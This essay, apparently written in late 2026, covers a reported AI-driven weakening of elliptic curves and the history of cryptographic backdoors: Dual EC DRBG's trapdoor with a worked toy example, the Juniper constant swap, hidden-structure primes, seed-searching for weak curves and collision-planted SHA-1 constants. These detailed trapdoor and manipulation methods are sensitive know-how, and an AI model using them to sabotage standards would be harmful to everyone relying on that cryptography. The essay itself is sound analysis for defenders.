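Outside experts tried to infer from the wording of the notices what had been broken. The NSA had told organisations to look for algorithms missing from its approved lists, such as elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer whose analysis appears in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the notices reported no progress in building quantum ones. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer, replied that the NSA had dropped the P-256 curve a decade earlier, so its absence from the list was weak evidence.

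On 3 December, Schneier updated *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) to say that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. He added that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet read real messages. Google and Mozilla began moving their browsers away from P-256, although Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* makes clear that nobody had told its engineers what the discovery was.

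On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

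In late October, a group in Bochum released an algorithm for elliptic curves that builds on the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Root.cz's Slovak-language article *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* explains. For a curve over a b-bit prime, its running time grows like 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)), slightly slower than the exponential growth of earlier general methods. The constant in the exponent is unknown, so the formula doesn't give an actual running time for P-256. The companies may have a practical version of this idea or something unrelated, and outsiders cannot tell which.

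### Advice from people who hold secret attacks

People are now choosing algorithms on the advice of organisations that know of attacks the public has not seen. The NSA's advice surprised Schneier because the post-quantum schemes are newer and less studied, which would normally make them more vulnerable to AI. The companies say their findings do not affect these schemes, which may well be true, but outsiders cannot check.

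Human cryptographers designed ML-KEM and ML-DSA in an open competition before the current models existed, so the AI companies, unlike a dishonest designer, cannot have planted anything in them. They could still steer people towards a scheme they know how to break, but there is decent evidence against that. Anthropic published a result that makes the recommended standards look slightly worse, and both companies are bringing forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NSA requires the largest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA at all classification levels, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. These incentives deserve about the same weight as the similar ones Dickie George cited for DES, because they make sabotage unlikely but don't rule it out.

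The main argument for withholding the methods is that replacing cryptography takes time. Mozilla reports that post-quantum encryption protects 52% of the secure connections that Firefox starts, leaving nearly half without it. Its engineers assume that well-resourced governments might now be able to break at least one widely used public-key system. Publishing a method could give many more people the same ability while those connections are still exposed. It would also help anyone who has stored old traffic.

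The argument against secrecy is that it may not last long and leaves defenders uncertain in the meantime. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and they point out that other countries have laboratories too. Schneier expects OpenAI's halt on cryptography research to help for only a few months, until openly available models catch up. The notices may also have shortened the delay by giving others an idea of where to look. Ducas said of the HAWK attack that finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step.

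Meanwhile, defenders don't know what kind of attack to prepare for. int08h points out that an attack that needs only a public key is very different from one that needs many signatures from the same device or a giant precomputed table. Replacing keys more often might help against an attack that needs many signatures. Secrecy also encourages rumours. The mathematician Elliot Glazer called it shameful that Anthropic and its reviewers had kept the lattice results quiet for weeks. He said the attack was harmless and the silence caused unnecessary panic.

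On balance, the companies have good reason to withhold a working method for a limited time. They have less reason to withhold the names of the affected algorithms, since attackers can read the same clues as everyone else. They could also publish their failed attacks, as Peikert has asked, and say how much effort they spent on each system, as CIRG suggests. A record of failed attacks on ML-KEM would give outsiders some evidence for the assurance they now have to take on trust.

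The companies are strengthening the safeguards on their models, including the ones they sell, to stop anyone from using them to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This could widen the gap, because the safeguards may block an outside reviewer from testing ML-KEM, which is widely used, while the companies' own researchers can continue.

### What machines have designed

Machines have a much shorter record as designers, and none of the best-known results is close to becoming a standard. In 2002 a group of physicists proposed a way to agree on a key using two neural networks, which exchange outputs and adjust themselves until their internal settings match. Alexander Klimov, Anton Mityagin and Adi Shamir broke it the same year in three ways. In 2016 Martín Abadi and David Andersen at Google trained two networks to exchange short messages that a third network could not read. That experiment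 showed that networks can learn a form of encryption, but resisting one small neural network is very weak evidence that the encryption is secure.

Researchers have also used genetic algorithms and other automated searches to look for S-boxes. A common measure of S-box quality is nonlinearity, the smallest number of the 256 possible inputs on which any combination of the output bits differs from its nearest linear function. Higher scores are better. The AES S-box, which comes from a short algebraic formula, scores 112, while searches that start from random tables typically get stuck at around 104. A cipher with excellent S-boxes can still be weak, because the S-box is only one component.

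Language models became good at this kind of mathematics too recently to have produced an established primitive. The nine signature schemes in NIST's third round were submitted in response to a 2022 call, and according to Anthropic, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers as late as mid-2025. A new cipher must also withstand years of attacks before cautious users will adopt it, so even an excellent design from 2026 would not yet have that evidence.

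AI may enter the standards in smaller ways first. NIST lets the third-round teams submit updated specifications, and nothing obvious prevents a team from asking a model to suggest a faster variant or better parameters. A team that adopts even one constant or lookup table suggested by a model accepts some of the risk of a machine-designed primitive. CIRG used AI models to optimise the lattice attack and estimate the computing resources it requires, and such estimates help designers decide how large keys should be. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Wall Street Journal that a weakness in post-quantum encryption would be a reason to use AI to develop future standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*.

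### How far AI will outrun human designs

In October 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote a series of posts about the possibility that AI will vastly outperform humans at breaking ciphers and public-key schemes. In *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2026) called the posts rather pessimistic and said he had more faith in cryptographers' habit of over-engineering their designs.

For ciphers, the public evidence so far supports Schneier's view. Claude's best attacks fall three rounds short of the full AES-128, 11 short of LEA and 26 short of Serpent. This is limited reassurance, because the attacks came from a few months of work by non-cryptographers using a model that newer models have surpassed.

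Public-key schemes look more vulnerable, as Schneier expected. He quoted the codebreaker Ian Cassels, who described cryptography as a mixture of mathematics and muddle, and public-key schemes contain very little muddle. HAWK also had a thin safety margin. Ducas said the team had deliberately pushed for efficiency and gone one step too far, so HAWK's failure is compatible with Schneier's confidence in designs with wider margins.

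The case of elliptic curves is harder to explain. Schneier had ranked them between the lattice schemes and RSA in difficulty. If Valsorda's reading is right, 256-bit curves have weakened first, despite decades of study, while the lattice standards have lost almost no practical security.

The engineer Moxie Marlinspike gave a reason to think factoring, and so RSA, will hold out longer. Language models do well by connecting specialised fields that few people know both of, as Claude did when it combined several existing results on lattices to attack HAWK. But factoring is so famous that mathematicians in any field would probably have noticed a connection to it already. Elliptic curves have had much of the same attention from cryptographers since the 1980s, so a serious break there would weaken Marlinspike's argument as well as Schneier's. How much depends on how many of P-256's 128 bits of security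 remain, which Anthropic and OpenAI have not released.

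## Trapdoors that rest on a secret number

P-256 is also the curve used in Dual EC DRBG (Dual EC for short), a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006 and that is suspected of containing a trapdoor. The standard fixes two points on the curve, P and Q. Anyone who knows how many copies of Q add up to P can predict everything the generator will produce.

Adam Young and Moti Yung described this kind of attack in the 1990s and named it kleptography. The attacker builds the equivalent of a public key into someone else's cryptography, so that the cryptography's outputs leak secrets to whoever holds the matching secret key but look normal to everyone else. Theorists had long discussed random number generators as a target, but *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) concluded from a case at Juniper Networks that the threat was more real than the academic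 literature had suggested.

### How the secret number works

Dual EC keeps a secret 256-bit number s, its state. Leaving out some details, each time a program asks for random bits, the generator multiplies both points by s and keeps only the first coordinate of each result, written x(…):

- output = x(sQ)
- next state = x(sP)

The generator discards the first 16 bits of the output and returns the other 240 (30 bytes). To recover s from the output, an outsider would have to solve the elliptic-curve problem described earlier.

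The trapdoor is a number d for which P = dQ. An attacker who knows d and sees an output can reconstruct the point sQ and multiply it by d. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP. The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, which lets the attacker compute the generator's later outputs.

Such a number always exists. Shumow and Ferguson point out in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* that the curve has a prime number of points, so P must equal dQ for some number d. The risk depends on whether anyone knows d. Finding it from P and Q takes about 2^128 steps with published methods, but a designer can choose d first and compute Q from it in a fraction of a second.

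Powers of whole numbers modulo 23 behave in the same way and are small enough to check by hand. Working modulo 23 means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23, and raising Q to the power s takes the place of multiplying a point by s. Let Q = 4 and d = 3. Then P = 4³ = 64, which leaves 18. Suppose the secret state is 5:

| Calculation | Before dividing | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's output, 4^5 | 1,024 | 12 |
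| Generator's next state, 18^5 | 1,889,568 | 3 |
| Attacker's calculation from the output, 12^3 | 1,728 | 3 |

The attacker now has the next state without ever seeing the 5, and can compute every later output. With numbers this small, anyone could find d by trying 1, 2 and 3, but that search is infeasible on P-256.

Dropping 16 bits of each output hardly slows the attacker, who can try all 65,536 possibilities for them. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014) explains that about half of these give an x-coordinate that no point on the curve has. Each of the others belongs to two points, (x, y) and (x, −y), but both lead to the same next state, so the attacker needs to try only one. That leaves about 2^15 candidates. The attacker computes the next output for each and compares it with the generator's actual next output.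 Shumow and Ferguson tested this with a Q of their own, and in every experiment 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state.

They suggested dropping about half the bits instead. The attacker would then have to test about 2^127 candidates, so the trapdoor would be useless even to someone who knew d. Generating the same amount of output would take roughly twice as much computation.

Dual EC's output also has a slight statistical bias, which cryptographers criticised in 2006. This defect is separate from the trapdoor and does not indicate that one exists. *The Twisted Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator* (Mui, Tang and Walsh, 2025), an MIT course project, presents a variant that removes the bias under suitable assumptions but can still contain a trapdoor.

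### From the first draft to the withdrawal

Dual EC appeared in a public draft in June 2004. That October the NIST cryptographer John Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented it at a NIST workshop, where its point Q came from. In his reply, reproduced in *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015), Johnson wrote that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". He added that Q could also have been generated like a standard base point, but that the NSA had rejected that idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. The private key in Johnson's message is the secret that opens the trapdoor. Kelsey said in 2014 that he hadn't understood at the time why this was significant.

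Other people did understand the trapdoor in 2005. In January of that year, Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom applied for a patent that covered both exploiting and preventing it. The application became public in July 2006, a month after NIST published the standard, and went largely unnoticed until 2013. Ferguson also reported the attack in 2005 to the committee preparing a parallel American standard.

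According to Kelsey, the NSA replied that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way and that other users could reasonably generate their own. NIST added instructions for doing so but advised against it, and would certify only products that used the points in the standard. Asecuritysite's *Dual EC* quotes Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, as later saying that the committee had responded to the concern by expanding its standard to include verifiably random points. That option was of little use to companies that needed certification.

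Shumow and Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, presented the attack publicly in August 2007. They said they did not know whether the designer knew d, and their slides said in capital letters that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. That November, Schneier wrote in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". NIST told him it had no evidence that anyone had, or would ever have, the secret numbers, and it kept Dual EC in the standard. But a designer who had kept d would have had no reason to leave evidence of it.

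Dual EC was the default random number generator in BSAFE, a cryptographic library that RSA Security sold to other companies. Most cryptographers at the time assumed that Dual EC was not in use, because experts had criticised it heavily and it was at least a hundred times slower than the alternatives.

In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described a programme costing $250 million a year to make commercial products easier to spy on, partly by influencing standards. The New York Times said that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness in Dual EC. In December Reuters reported that the agency had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE.

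In September 2013, NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC. It removed the generator from the standard in April 2014, according to slides by Checkoway and colleagues, and then reformed how it develops standards.

### What is documented and what is inferred

Nobody disputes the mathematics. Kelsey has confirmed that the NSA supplied Dual EC, and the 2004 e-mails show that a safer way of choosing Q was available and that the agency did not want Johnson to discuss it. The evidence for the $10 million contract is Reuters' reporting. There is no public proof that the NSA kept d or ever used it.

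RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said in 2014 that making Dual EC the default had allowed the company to meet government certification requirements. A timeline called *Dual EC DRBG* dates the default to 2004, two years before NIST published the standard that included Dual EC. RSA could have been preparing for a requirement it expected, but that doesn't explain why the NSA would pay the company to make Dual EC the default.

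Dickie George, the official who defended the NSA's part in DES, also offered an innocent explanation. He said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use, and that he had told NIST nobody else would adopt something so ugly and slow. This reasonably explains why the NSA wanted Dual EC in the standard, but it is harder to reconcile with the payment to RSA or the instruction to Johnson. The evidence that the NSA planted a trapdoor is strong, and most of it comes from leaked documents, e-mails and journalism. Someone who had only the algorithm could have shown that a trapdoor was possible, as Shumow and Ferguson did, but not that the NSA had planted one.

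### What the attack costs in practice

George challenged critics to generate their own points and show that the attack worked in real life. Checkoway and colleagues had published such a demonstration a month earlier. They studied four libraries that implement TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, and replaced the standard points with points for which they knew d. At the start of each TLS connection, a server sends some random bytes unencrypted and uses others to make secret keys. An attacker who knows d uses the visible bytes to find the generator's state, then computes the keys.

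The difficulty depends on how many consecutive bytes the server reveals. These are the longest times on a cluster of 16 processors:

| Library | What the attacker has to guess | Time |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | 16 dropped bits | about 2 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | 32 missing bits | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, several connections seen | 32 missing bits | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, one connection seen | about 34 bits | 3 hours |
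| OpenSSL, after a repair | 16 dropped bits and the time in microseconds | 83 minutes |

OpenSSL needed the repair because a bug stopped it from running with Dual EC at all, even though the library had passed certification. OpenSSL mixes extra data, such as a counter, into the generator's state. The 83-minute figure assumes that the attacker knows all of this data except the exact time, and every additional unknown bit doubles the work.

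These are modest costs for a government, and the attack works equally well on recorded traffic.

In March 2007 NIST revised Dual EC by adding a step after each request. This made the attacker's job easier, though it doesn't prove intent. In the original version, mixing in fresh data often blocks the attack. With the extra step, the attack works again as long as the attacker can guess the data. The step was officially meant to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the generator's state. Bernstein and colleagues say NIST could have done this more simply without helping an attacker. The revision mattered less in practice than this suggests, because none of the attacks that Checkoway and colleagues carried out depended on it.

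The US Defense Department also paid for a proposal called Extended Random, which would have made TLS reveal more random bytes. For a server that normally shows 28 bytes, this cuts the number of candidates from about 2^31 to 2^15. Project Bullrun's *Extended Random* (2014) found no way that the proposal improves security, and suggests that the NSA either mistakenly thought it would or wanted to exploit Dual EC more easily. The second explanation fits better with the leaked documents, but the proposal's text would be the same either way. BSAFE included Extended Random as an option, but it never became part of the TLS standard.

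### The constant that someone replaced at Juniper

Juniper Networks sells equipment for virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted links between sites such as a company's offices. In 2008 it added Dual EC to the software on its NetScreen devices, with its own Q. *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (Bloomberg, 2021) cites employees who said the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to Dual EC, and that the request had worried some of Juniper's engineers.

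In 2012 someone got into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with a different point. Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code. Bloomberg attributes the change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation.

Juniper had said in 2013 that its devices were safe because they used Dual EC only to feed a second, more secure generator. Checkoway and colleagues examined the software and found that the second generator never ran. Its loop ran only while a counter was at 31 or below, but the routine that called Dual EC used the same counter and left it at 32. The devices therefore sent out raw Dual EC output. The laboratory that certified the product missed this.

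Other changes in the 2008 release also helped an attacker. The devices had sent 20 random bytes unencrypted when they set up a connection, and the new version sent 32. The attack is feasible only with at least 26 or so. The researchers bought a NetScreen device, installed a Q whose secret they knew, and decrypted VPN connections using only each connection's traffic.

As far as anyone has shown, Juniper's own engineers made the 2008 changes. Juniper has never explained how it produced its original Q, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone knew the matching d before 2012. Juniper first responded to the break-in by restoring the original Q. It agreed to remove Dual EC only after press coverage of the researchers' findings.

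The intruders had to change little more than one constant and the expected result of a self-test. The new output was indistinguishable from the old, so neither users nor Juniper could have detected the change by testing the devices. This is a serious risk for a designer who plants a trapdoor believing that nobody else can use it. A rival who can edit the software doesn't need to learn d, because they can replace Q with one whose d they know.

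A trapdoor also stays exclusive only while the underlying math problem is hard. If the reports of December 2026 are right and P-256 is much weaker than people thought, whoever has the new attack might be able to compute d for the standard Q, or for either of Juniper's. They could then read any Dual EC traffic they had recorded.

### Primes with hidden structure

Anyone who read the Dual EC standard carefully could see that someone who knew a certain number could break the generator, but there is another kind of trapdoor that a reviewer can't detect.

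Two older public-key methods, DSA signatures and Diffie-Hellman key exchange, compute powers modulo a prime p, as in the toy example above, but with a p of several hundred digits. The secret key is an exponent, and recovering it from the public key is the discrete logarithm problem. Many users can share one prime, so whoever chooses it could choose a bad one.

The best general attack on such primes, the number field sieve, starts with two polynomials that share a root modulo p. It then searches for numbers that split into small factors, which is much faster if the polynomials have small coefficients. For most primes, the attacker has to use polynomials with fairly large coefficients. A few primes have a pair with exceptionally small coefficients, and in 1992 Daniel Gordon described how a designer could choose such a pair first, compute p from it, and publish only p.

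Fried, Gaudry and colleagues (2016), in *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation*, carried this out with a 1024-bit prime. It has 309 digits and looks random, but they had constructed it as

p = 1155u⁶ + 1090u⁵v + 440u⁴v² + 531u³v³ − 348u²v⁴ − 223uv⁵ − 1385v⁶

where u and v are particular 51-digit numbers. Building the prime took 12 core-hours, which means that one processor core could have done it in half a day. Solving the discrete logarithm took about 400 core-years, or a little over two months on academic computers. Nearly all of that work has to be done only once for each prime. Afterwards, finding an individual key took 80 minutes.

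Other researchers had needed about 5,000 core-years for an ordinary prime of only 768 bits, though the comparison is rough because the two teams used different software and slightly different kinds of prime. The special hardware needed for an ordinary 1024-bit prime was estimated to cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The structure is hard to see because the small coefficients could be almost anything. A reviewer who guessed all seven could recover u and v quickly, but there are more than 2^80 possible sets. The usual attack on the 160-bit keys that go with such a prime takes about 2^80 steps, and each step is faster than checking one set of coefficients. Searching for the trapdoor therefore takes more work than breaking a key without it.

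Fried and colleagues searched more than two million primes in real use for badly hidden structure. They found only a few, all with an obvious special form, such as 2^1024 − 1093337. This is mildly reassuring about careless designers, but the search could not rule out well-hidden trapdoors, since it would have missed the trapdoored prime that the researchers had built themselves.

Experts had underestimated the danger. At a conference panel in 1992, most speakers thought it would be difficult to build such a trapdoor that nobody could detect. They had some reason to think so, because the primes under discussion had 512 bits, and designers then had too few suitable polynomials to hide their choice among. Larger primes and a better understanding of the sieve removed that obstacle. Reviewers who now say that nobody could hide a trapdoor in some new primitive may be making the same mistake, and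 a designer who knows much more than they do would discover it first.

As a defence, the US signature standard recommended generating the prime from a random seed and publishing the seed so that others could repeat the calculation. But publishing the seed was optional, and few people did. In 2015, 37% of the million most popular websites supported one 1024-bit prime that came built into the Apache web server without a published seed.

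Larger primes reduce the danger but don't remove it. Fried and colleagues estimated that an attacker who knew the trapdoor in a 2048-bit prime would still need about 6.4 billion core-years of computation. That was out of reach for any attacker they could foresee, but well below what users of such a prime expect an attack to require.

### Proof that nobody knows the number

A reviewer who has only the finished constant cannot rule out either kind of trapdoor. A designer cannot prove that they deleted a secret number, since another copy might exist. The reviewer can instead demand that the designer produce the constant by a method that never gives anyone the secret.

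For Dual EC, such a method would hash a published seed and use the result as the first coordinate of Q, trying again if no point on the curve has that coordinate. Anyone can repeat the calculation. The designer can't start from a chosen d and work towards Q, because that would require finding a seed that hashes to a particular value. The choice of P must be constrained too, because a designer free to choose it could generate Q honestly and then set P = dQ. The Certicom patent application therefore specifies a P that is either verifiable in the same way or already established. Dual EC uses the standard base point of P-256 as P. The origin of that point is still unexplained, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), although a Claude model traced the curve's seed that October.

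A dishonest designer would have almost no chance of finding one of these trapdoors by trying many seeds. P-256 has about 2^256 points. Even if the designer had listed 2^100 points with a known d, each new seed would have only about a one in 2^156 chance of producing one of them. Primes with the structure that Fried and colleagues used are rarer still, at fewer than one in 2^500 numbers of that size. Trying many seeds becomes a real danger when weak constants are more common, which is the case rigid generation is meant to address.

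Shumow and Ferguson also suggested generating a new random Q for each copy of the generator. This protects users who generate Q themselves and discard the secret number. Juniper's customers had to trust a Q that somebody else had generated, so they were no better off than with the NSA's.

A reviewer should ask for the origin of every fixed constant in a machine's proposal, including those that seem harmless. Kelsey asked where Q came from in 2004 and received a fairly candid answer, but he still didn't see the attack. Reviewers who know less mathematics than the designer may not recognise which constants could hide a secret.

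## Unexplained constants and how to rule out a search for bad ones

Hashing a published seed keeps out trapdoors like the one in Dual EC, but other weaknesses could be common enough to find by searching. A designer who knows an attack that works on one elliptic curve in a million can generate curves until one is weak, then publish it with an innocent explanation. This is an ordinary backdoor rather than a trapdoor, because the curve contains no secret number.

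### How the search works

If one acceptable curve in 2^20 is weak, the designer will need 2^20 = 1,048,576 tries on average to find one. More generally, if a fraction ε of curves is weak, the chance of finding at least one in N tries is 1 − (1 − ε)^N (*Failures in NISTs ECC standards*, 2016). For ε = 2^−20, the chance is 63% after 2^20 tries and 95% after three times as many.

The designer must also discard curves that fail the public tests. Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, estimate that about one 256-bit curve in 2^8 meets the main requirement, a prime number of points. The search therefore covers about 2^28 curves, or 268 million.

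The amount of computation needed depends on how easily the designer can recognise a weak curve. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) needed 78 minutes on one processor core to run the public tests on 1,131 curves, about four seconds each. At that speed, testing 2^28 curves would take a thousand cores 13 days. If the designer can spot a weak curve from its coefficients alone, a graphics card can do the first pass in seconds, leaving about 256 curves to test in full.

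A designer can still search for a weak curve when curves are generated by hashing a seed. The hash stops the designer from choosing a curve and working backwards to a seed, but the search only runs the hash forwards. The designer hashes a seed, examines the resulting curve, and tries another seed if the curve is sound. The discarded seeds leave no trace, and the published seed passes verification exactly as an honestly chosen one would.

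Bernstein and colleagues demonstrated this by searching for a harmless pattern in place of a real weakness, a curve coefficient that begins with the hexadecimal digits BADA55EC. This happens once in 2^32 times. They also required the curve to pass a stricter set of public tests, which only about one curve in 2^15 passes. A cluster of 41 graphics cards found such a curve over the same prime as P-256 within seven hours, after roughly 2^47 hashes.

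### Where P-256 came from

P-256 has the equation y² = x³ − 3x + b. The number b comes from a 160-bit seed, c49d3608 86e70493 6a6678e1 139d26b7 819f7e90, in three steps:

1. Hash the seed with SHA-1, add one to the seed, hash it again, and join the two results.
2. Keep the last 255 bits and read them as a number c.
3. Find a b for which b²c = −27 modulo the curve's prime. About half of all seeds have a solution.

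The NSA supplied the seed. According to Koblitz and Menezes, a standards committee wanted randomly generated curves because mathematicians had just announced a new class of weak curves, and a random curve was unlikely to belong to any weak class not yet discovered. Counting the points on a random curve was very hard in 1997, and an NSA representative offered to provide suitable curves. The committee's standard claimed that checking the hash "serves as proof" that the parameters were random. *Rigidity*, a page on Bernstein and Tanja Lange's SafeCurves site, points out that the check shows only that the coefficients came from SHA-1.

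The seed's origin was unknown until a Claude model traced it in October 2026. Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* says that the NSA mathematician Jerry Solinas reportedly made the seeds by hashing English sentences, something like "Jerry deserves a raise." Solinas lost the exact wording when he changed computers, could not reconstruct it, and died in 2023. Weis's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters* reports that he asked NIST for its records on the seeds' origin in 2019, and NIST replied that it had none.

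Even a known sentence leaves the designer some freedom. Most hashes don't give a usable curve, so Solinas probably added a counter to his sentence and increased it until one did. Valsorda calculates that an honest search for P-256 has a 99% chance of finishing before the counter reaches 1,175. Using the counter to search for a one-in-2^20 weakness would typically take it into the hundreds of millions, which would look suspicious. But a designer could avoid this by trying a million sentences and keeping the counter small for each.

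### The case for and against a planted weakness

The suspicion began when the curves were published. In 1999 the cryptographer Michael Scott pointed out that the NSA could have searched through a million seeds for a weak curve. He suggested taking b from the digits of π instead, and asked, "Do they want to be distrusted?" After the Snowden leaks in 2013, Schneier wrote that he no longer trusted the constants.

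Koblitz and Menezes think a planted weakness is highly implausible, mainly because the class of weak curves would have to be so large. There are about 2^257 different curves over the prime that P-256 uses, and about 2^249 of them pass the public tests. If one in 2^40 of those were weak, the NSA would have needed to try about 2^48 seeds to find one, and the weak class would contain about 2^209 curves. A more common weakness would make the search easier but the class even larger. Koblitz and Menezes doubt that academics could have overlooked such a huge family since 1997, a period in which researchers found no new weak classes of this type of curve.

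Bernstein and Lange replied that a far smaller class, of about 2^61 weak curves, would have been enough for the NSA. A mathematical map links any two curves with the same number of points, and anyone who can compute the map can transfer the problem of finding a key from one curve to the other. The NSA could therefore have generated ordinary curves from seeds until one had the same number of points as a known weak curve. Koblitz and Menezes accepted that they had overstated the difficulty, but estimated that this method needs at least 2^86 bit operations, almost certainly too many for the NSA in 1997. That number would be a much smaller obstacle for an organisation with a modern data centre.

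They also argue that a weak P-256 would have put the NSA's own side at risk, since the agency approved the curve for classified government communications. Dickie George made the same argument about DES, and it is fairly persuasive here because the suspected weakness isn't a trapdoor. Their historical argument is weaker. They say the NSA's defensive branch made the curves in the 1990s, before the offensive side became dominant after 2001, but the agency had already pushed for a shorter DES key in the 1970s.

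The argument that academics would have noticed is somewhat weaker than it was in 2015, because outside experts evidently missed the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026. But this falls well short of showing that in 1997 the NSA knew of a weak class that nobody else found for decades.

### The retirement of P-256

In the days after the NSA's warning of 2 December 2026, Google and Mozilla moved to retire P-256 from web certificates, the signed files that prove a site's identity. Martin (2026) reports in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* that from mid-March 2027 Chrome will show a full-page warning when a certificate authority in a site's chain signs with P-256. Mozilla set no date. CNA cites figures showing that just over half of the hundreds of millions of certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key.

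Nobody with direct knowledge of the AI discoveries has publicly named an affected algorithm. Google did not explain why it singled out P-256. Martin notes that Google may just be following NSA guidance, because Google recommended certificates that comply with an older NSA standard that never allowed P-256.

The NSA dropped P-256 from its recommended list in 2015 and kept P-384, a larger curve made in the same way. Koblitz and Menezes considered whether the agency had found a faster general attack. The usual attack on a curve with n points takes about n^(1/2) steps, which is 2^128 for P-256. If the NSA had one that took n^(1/3) steps, P-256 would offer only about 85 bits of security, and users would need P-384 for 128 bits. Koblitz and Menezes also suggested that the NSA may simply have expected ordinary attacks on P-256 to become practical within a few decades.

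A mathematical weakness in P-256 would not by itself show that anyone planted it. If the attack exploiting it works on every 256-bit curve, the seed is irrelevant. If it works on only one curve in a million, a randomly chosen seed would have had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a vulnerable curve, and the case for a deliberate search would be strong. Investigators could then check whether the other curves that the NSA generated from seeds belong to the same vulnerable class. The NSA still recommends P-384, which has its own unexplained seed. That fits better with a general attack that affects smaller curves first than with a deliberate search, but the NSA is also the suspect, so its recommendation isn't independent evidence.

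### A million good reasons

Scott suggested using the digits of a well-known number such as π, since nobody can choose those digits. Brainpool, a German consortium, derived its curves from π and e in 2005. Bernstein and colleagues then showed how much freedom this method still leaves the designer.

"How to Manipulate Curve Standards" presented a new 224-bit curve as an improvement on Brainpool's. The curve's generation procedure started from cos(1), an unsurprising choice given that the hash function MD5 already used sin(1). It also replaced SHA-1 with the newer SHA-3 and simplified the search for acceptable coefficients. Every step sounded reasonable, but one of the coefficients contained the hexadecimal digits BADA55, which should happen by chance in about one in 2^17 curves.

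The researchers had chosen that string in advance and tried about 2^20 procedures until some of them produced it. They had only a few options for each decision, but the combinations multiplied:

| Decision | Options tried |
|---|---|
| Well-known number, or its reciprocal | almost 34 |
| Where to start reading its digits, and whether to round | about 3 |
| Hash function | 10 |
| Size and position of the counter | 9 |
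| Length of the hash input, and byte order | 12 |
| How to derive one coefficient's seed from the other's | 8 |

Multiplying these gives about 900,000, close to 2^20. The team estimated that varying the prime, the shape of the curve and other details would raise the number above 2^30. In their experience, people who see only one procedure find it hard to imagine that so many others could exist.

Bernstein and colleagues also found that few people check whether curves came from the stated procedure. None of Brainpool's published curves below 512 bits came from the procedure in its standard. A document from a few years later described a procedure that did produce them, but the researchers found no mention of the mismatch in Brainpool's documents. They did not claim that anyone had used this kind of manipulation to plant a weakness.

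### Constants built around a collision

A designer who controls the constants may not need a secret class of weak ones. SHA-1 uses four 32-bit constants, each in 20 of its 80 steps. *Malicious Hashing*, a 2014 paper on sabotaged versions of SHA-1, described variants that differed from the original only in these constants, by an average of 40 bits out of 128. It gave examples of programs, archives and images that collide under these variants, when attacks on the real SHA-1 were still theoretical.

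The researchers used a form of differential cryptanalysis. In a collision attack on SHA-1, the attacker tracks a small difference between two messages through the function's steps and tries to make it cancel out by the end. Normally the attacker can adjust only the messages, but the researchers could also adjust the constants, which gave them enough extra freedom to make the differences cancel for one particular pair of 512-bit blocks.

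With a single such pair, the designer can make two files that begin with the two colliding blocks and are otherwise identical. Each file contains both a harmless program and a malicious one, and the bytes that differ determine which one runs. The files have the same hash, so a signature on the file that runs the harmless program is also valid for the one that runs the malicious program.

The Malicious SHA-1 project says that its variants are as strong as the original against anyone who doesn't know the colliding pair. The pair therefore works like a trapdoor's secret, at least until the designer uses it. After that, anyone who receives both files can copy the colliding blocks and add their own programs.

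The original SHA-1 takes its constants from the square roots of 2, 3, 5 and 10. According to the project, this leaves little room for manipulation, though a designer could gain some freedom by varying the operations or how far each step rotates the bits. Companies that sell pay-TV systems and games consoles sometimes change the constants of a standard algorithm for each customer. Those customers should ask how the supplier chose the new ones.

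### Rules that leave fewer choices

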